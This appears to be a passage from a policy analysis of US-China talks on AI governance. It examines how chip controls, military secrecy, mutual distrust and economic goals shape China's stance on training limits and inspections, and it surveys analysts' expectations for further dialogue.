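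**Chip controls** give China a reason to ask for something in return for limiting training. China already struggles to buy the best chips, so a limit would be a poor bargain unless it came with easier access to them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that new American chip restrictions caused fresh friction in November, just before the Shenzhen meeting. The two sides still set a date for the next AI dialogue. But chip controls could prevent China from committing to declare its computing capacity, particularly while American authorities are investigating alleged smuggling.

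**Military secrecy** explains why China would resist inspections, as it does in nuclear arms control. It explains the refusals at the REAIM summits less well, because those texts were not legally binding and gave no one access to Chinese weapons, so signing would have revealed little. The army may instead want to keep its freedom to adopt new systems, or fear that a general promise will lead to more intrusive demands later. The 2024 nuclear statement carried less of that risk, because Chinese leaders presumably had no wish to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

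**Distrust of American compliance** matters more for a limit on AI training than for a channel for reporting incidents. If the United States failed to report an incident, China would lose some information, but if it secretly broke a training limit, China could lose a military or economic advantage with no time to recover it. Trump's hostility to regulation gives Chinese negotiators another reason for doubt, since a president who rejects limits in public may not enforce one on American companies. In theory, this distrust should make China want verification, but inspections that caught American cheating would also expose Chinese data centres, and China's record suggests it would find that hard to accept.

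**Economic priorities** stay the same whoever is president. In August 2025 China's cabinet set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government with those goals has an interest in rules that prevent accidents without slowing the industry. Consistent with this, China's official statements almost always mention AI's benefits together with its risks, and the two countries' dialogue covers both.

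Economic priorities and concern about relative power best explain why China has not proposed a ceiling, and secrecy best explains why none of its proposals includes foreign inspectors. The known decisions can be explained without public opinion, and nothing in the public record shows that it also held leaders back, though private papers might.

A real offer would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the United States offered to relax some chip controls in return for shared test results and China agreed, that would suggest the controls had probably been a major obstacle. If China accepted testing for commercial models but kept refusing anything involving the army, concerns about secrecy or military freedom would seem more important.

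### Can the talks go beyond September's agreement?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks US-China talks on AI cannot go very far. He told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In his view, Trump felt able to approve discussions because he was confident that the United States was ahead. If so, a narrower American lead might make Washington less willing to talk just as Beijing felt more secure about doing so.

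George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, expected trade in farm goods to move faster than contentious subjects such as AI and chip controls. He thought easier deals might build trust for the harder ones. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports other analysts' doubts about the wider relationship after Shenzhen. They linked these doubts to the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington. The only domestic politics these analysts discuss is American. Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and Chen thought a farm deal could help Trump in agricultural states.

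Others expect more from the talks, at least eventually. After the May summit, Fudan University's centre for AI governance (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and welcomed a more pragmatic framework for discussing AI. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* was more cautious about the new channels, calling their promise uncertain.

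In a 2026 opinion article for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the Chinese and US governments discuss what developers must do before they release an AI system. This would go well beyond a hotline, but it would build on duties that Chinese developers already have. If each government wrote and enforced its own rules, China could agree without admitting a foreign inspector, and respondents who preferred national rules would have little to object to. China would find it harder to agree to a common test with results that both governments could see, because it would have to show its rival what its models can do.
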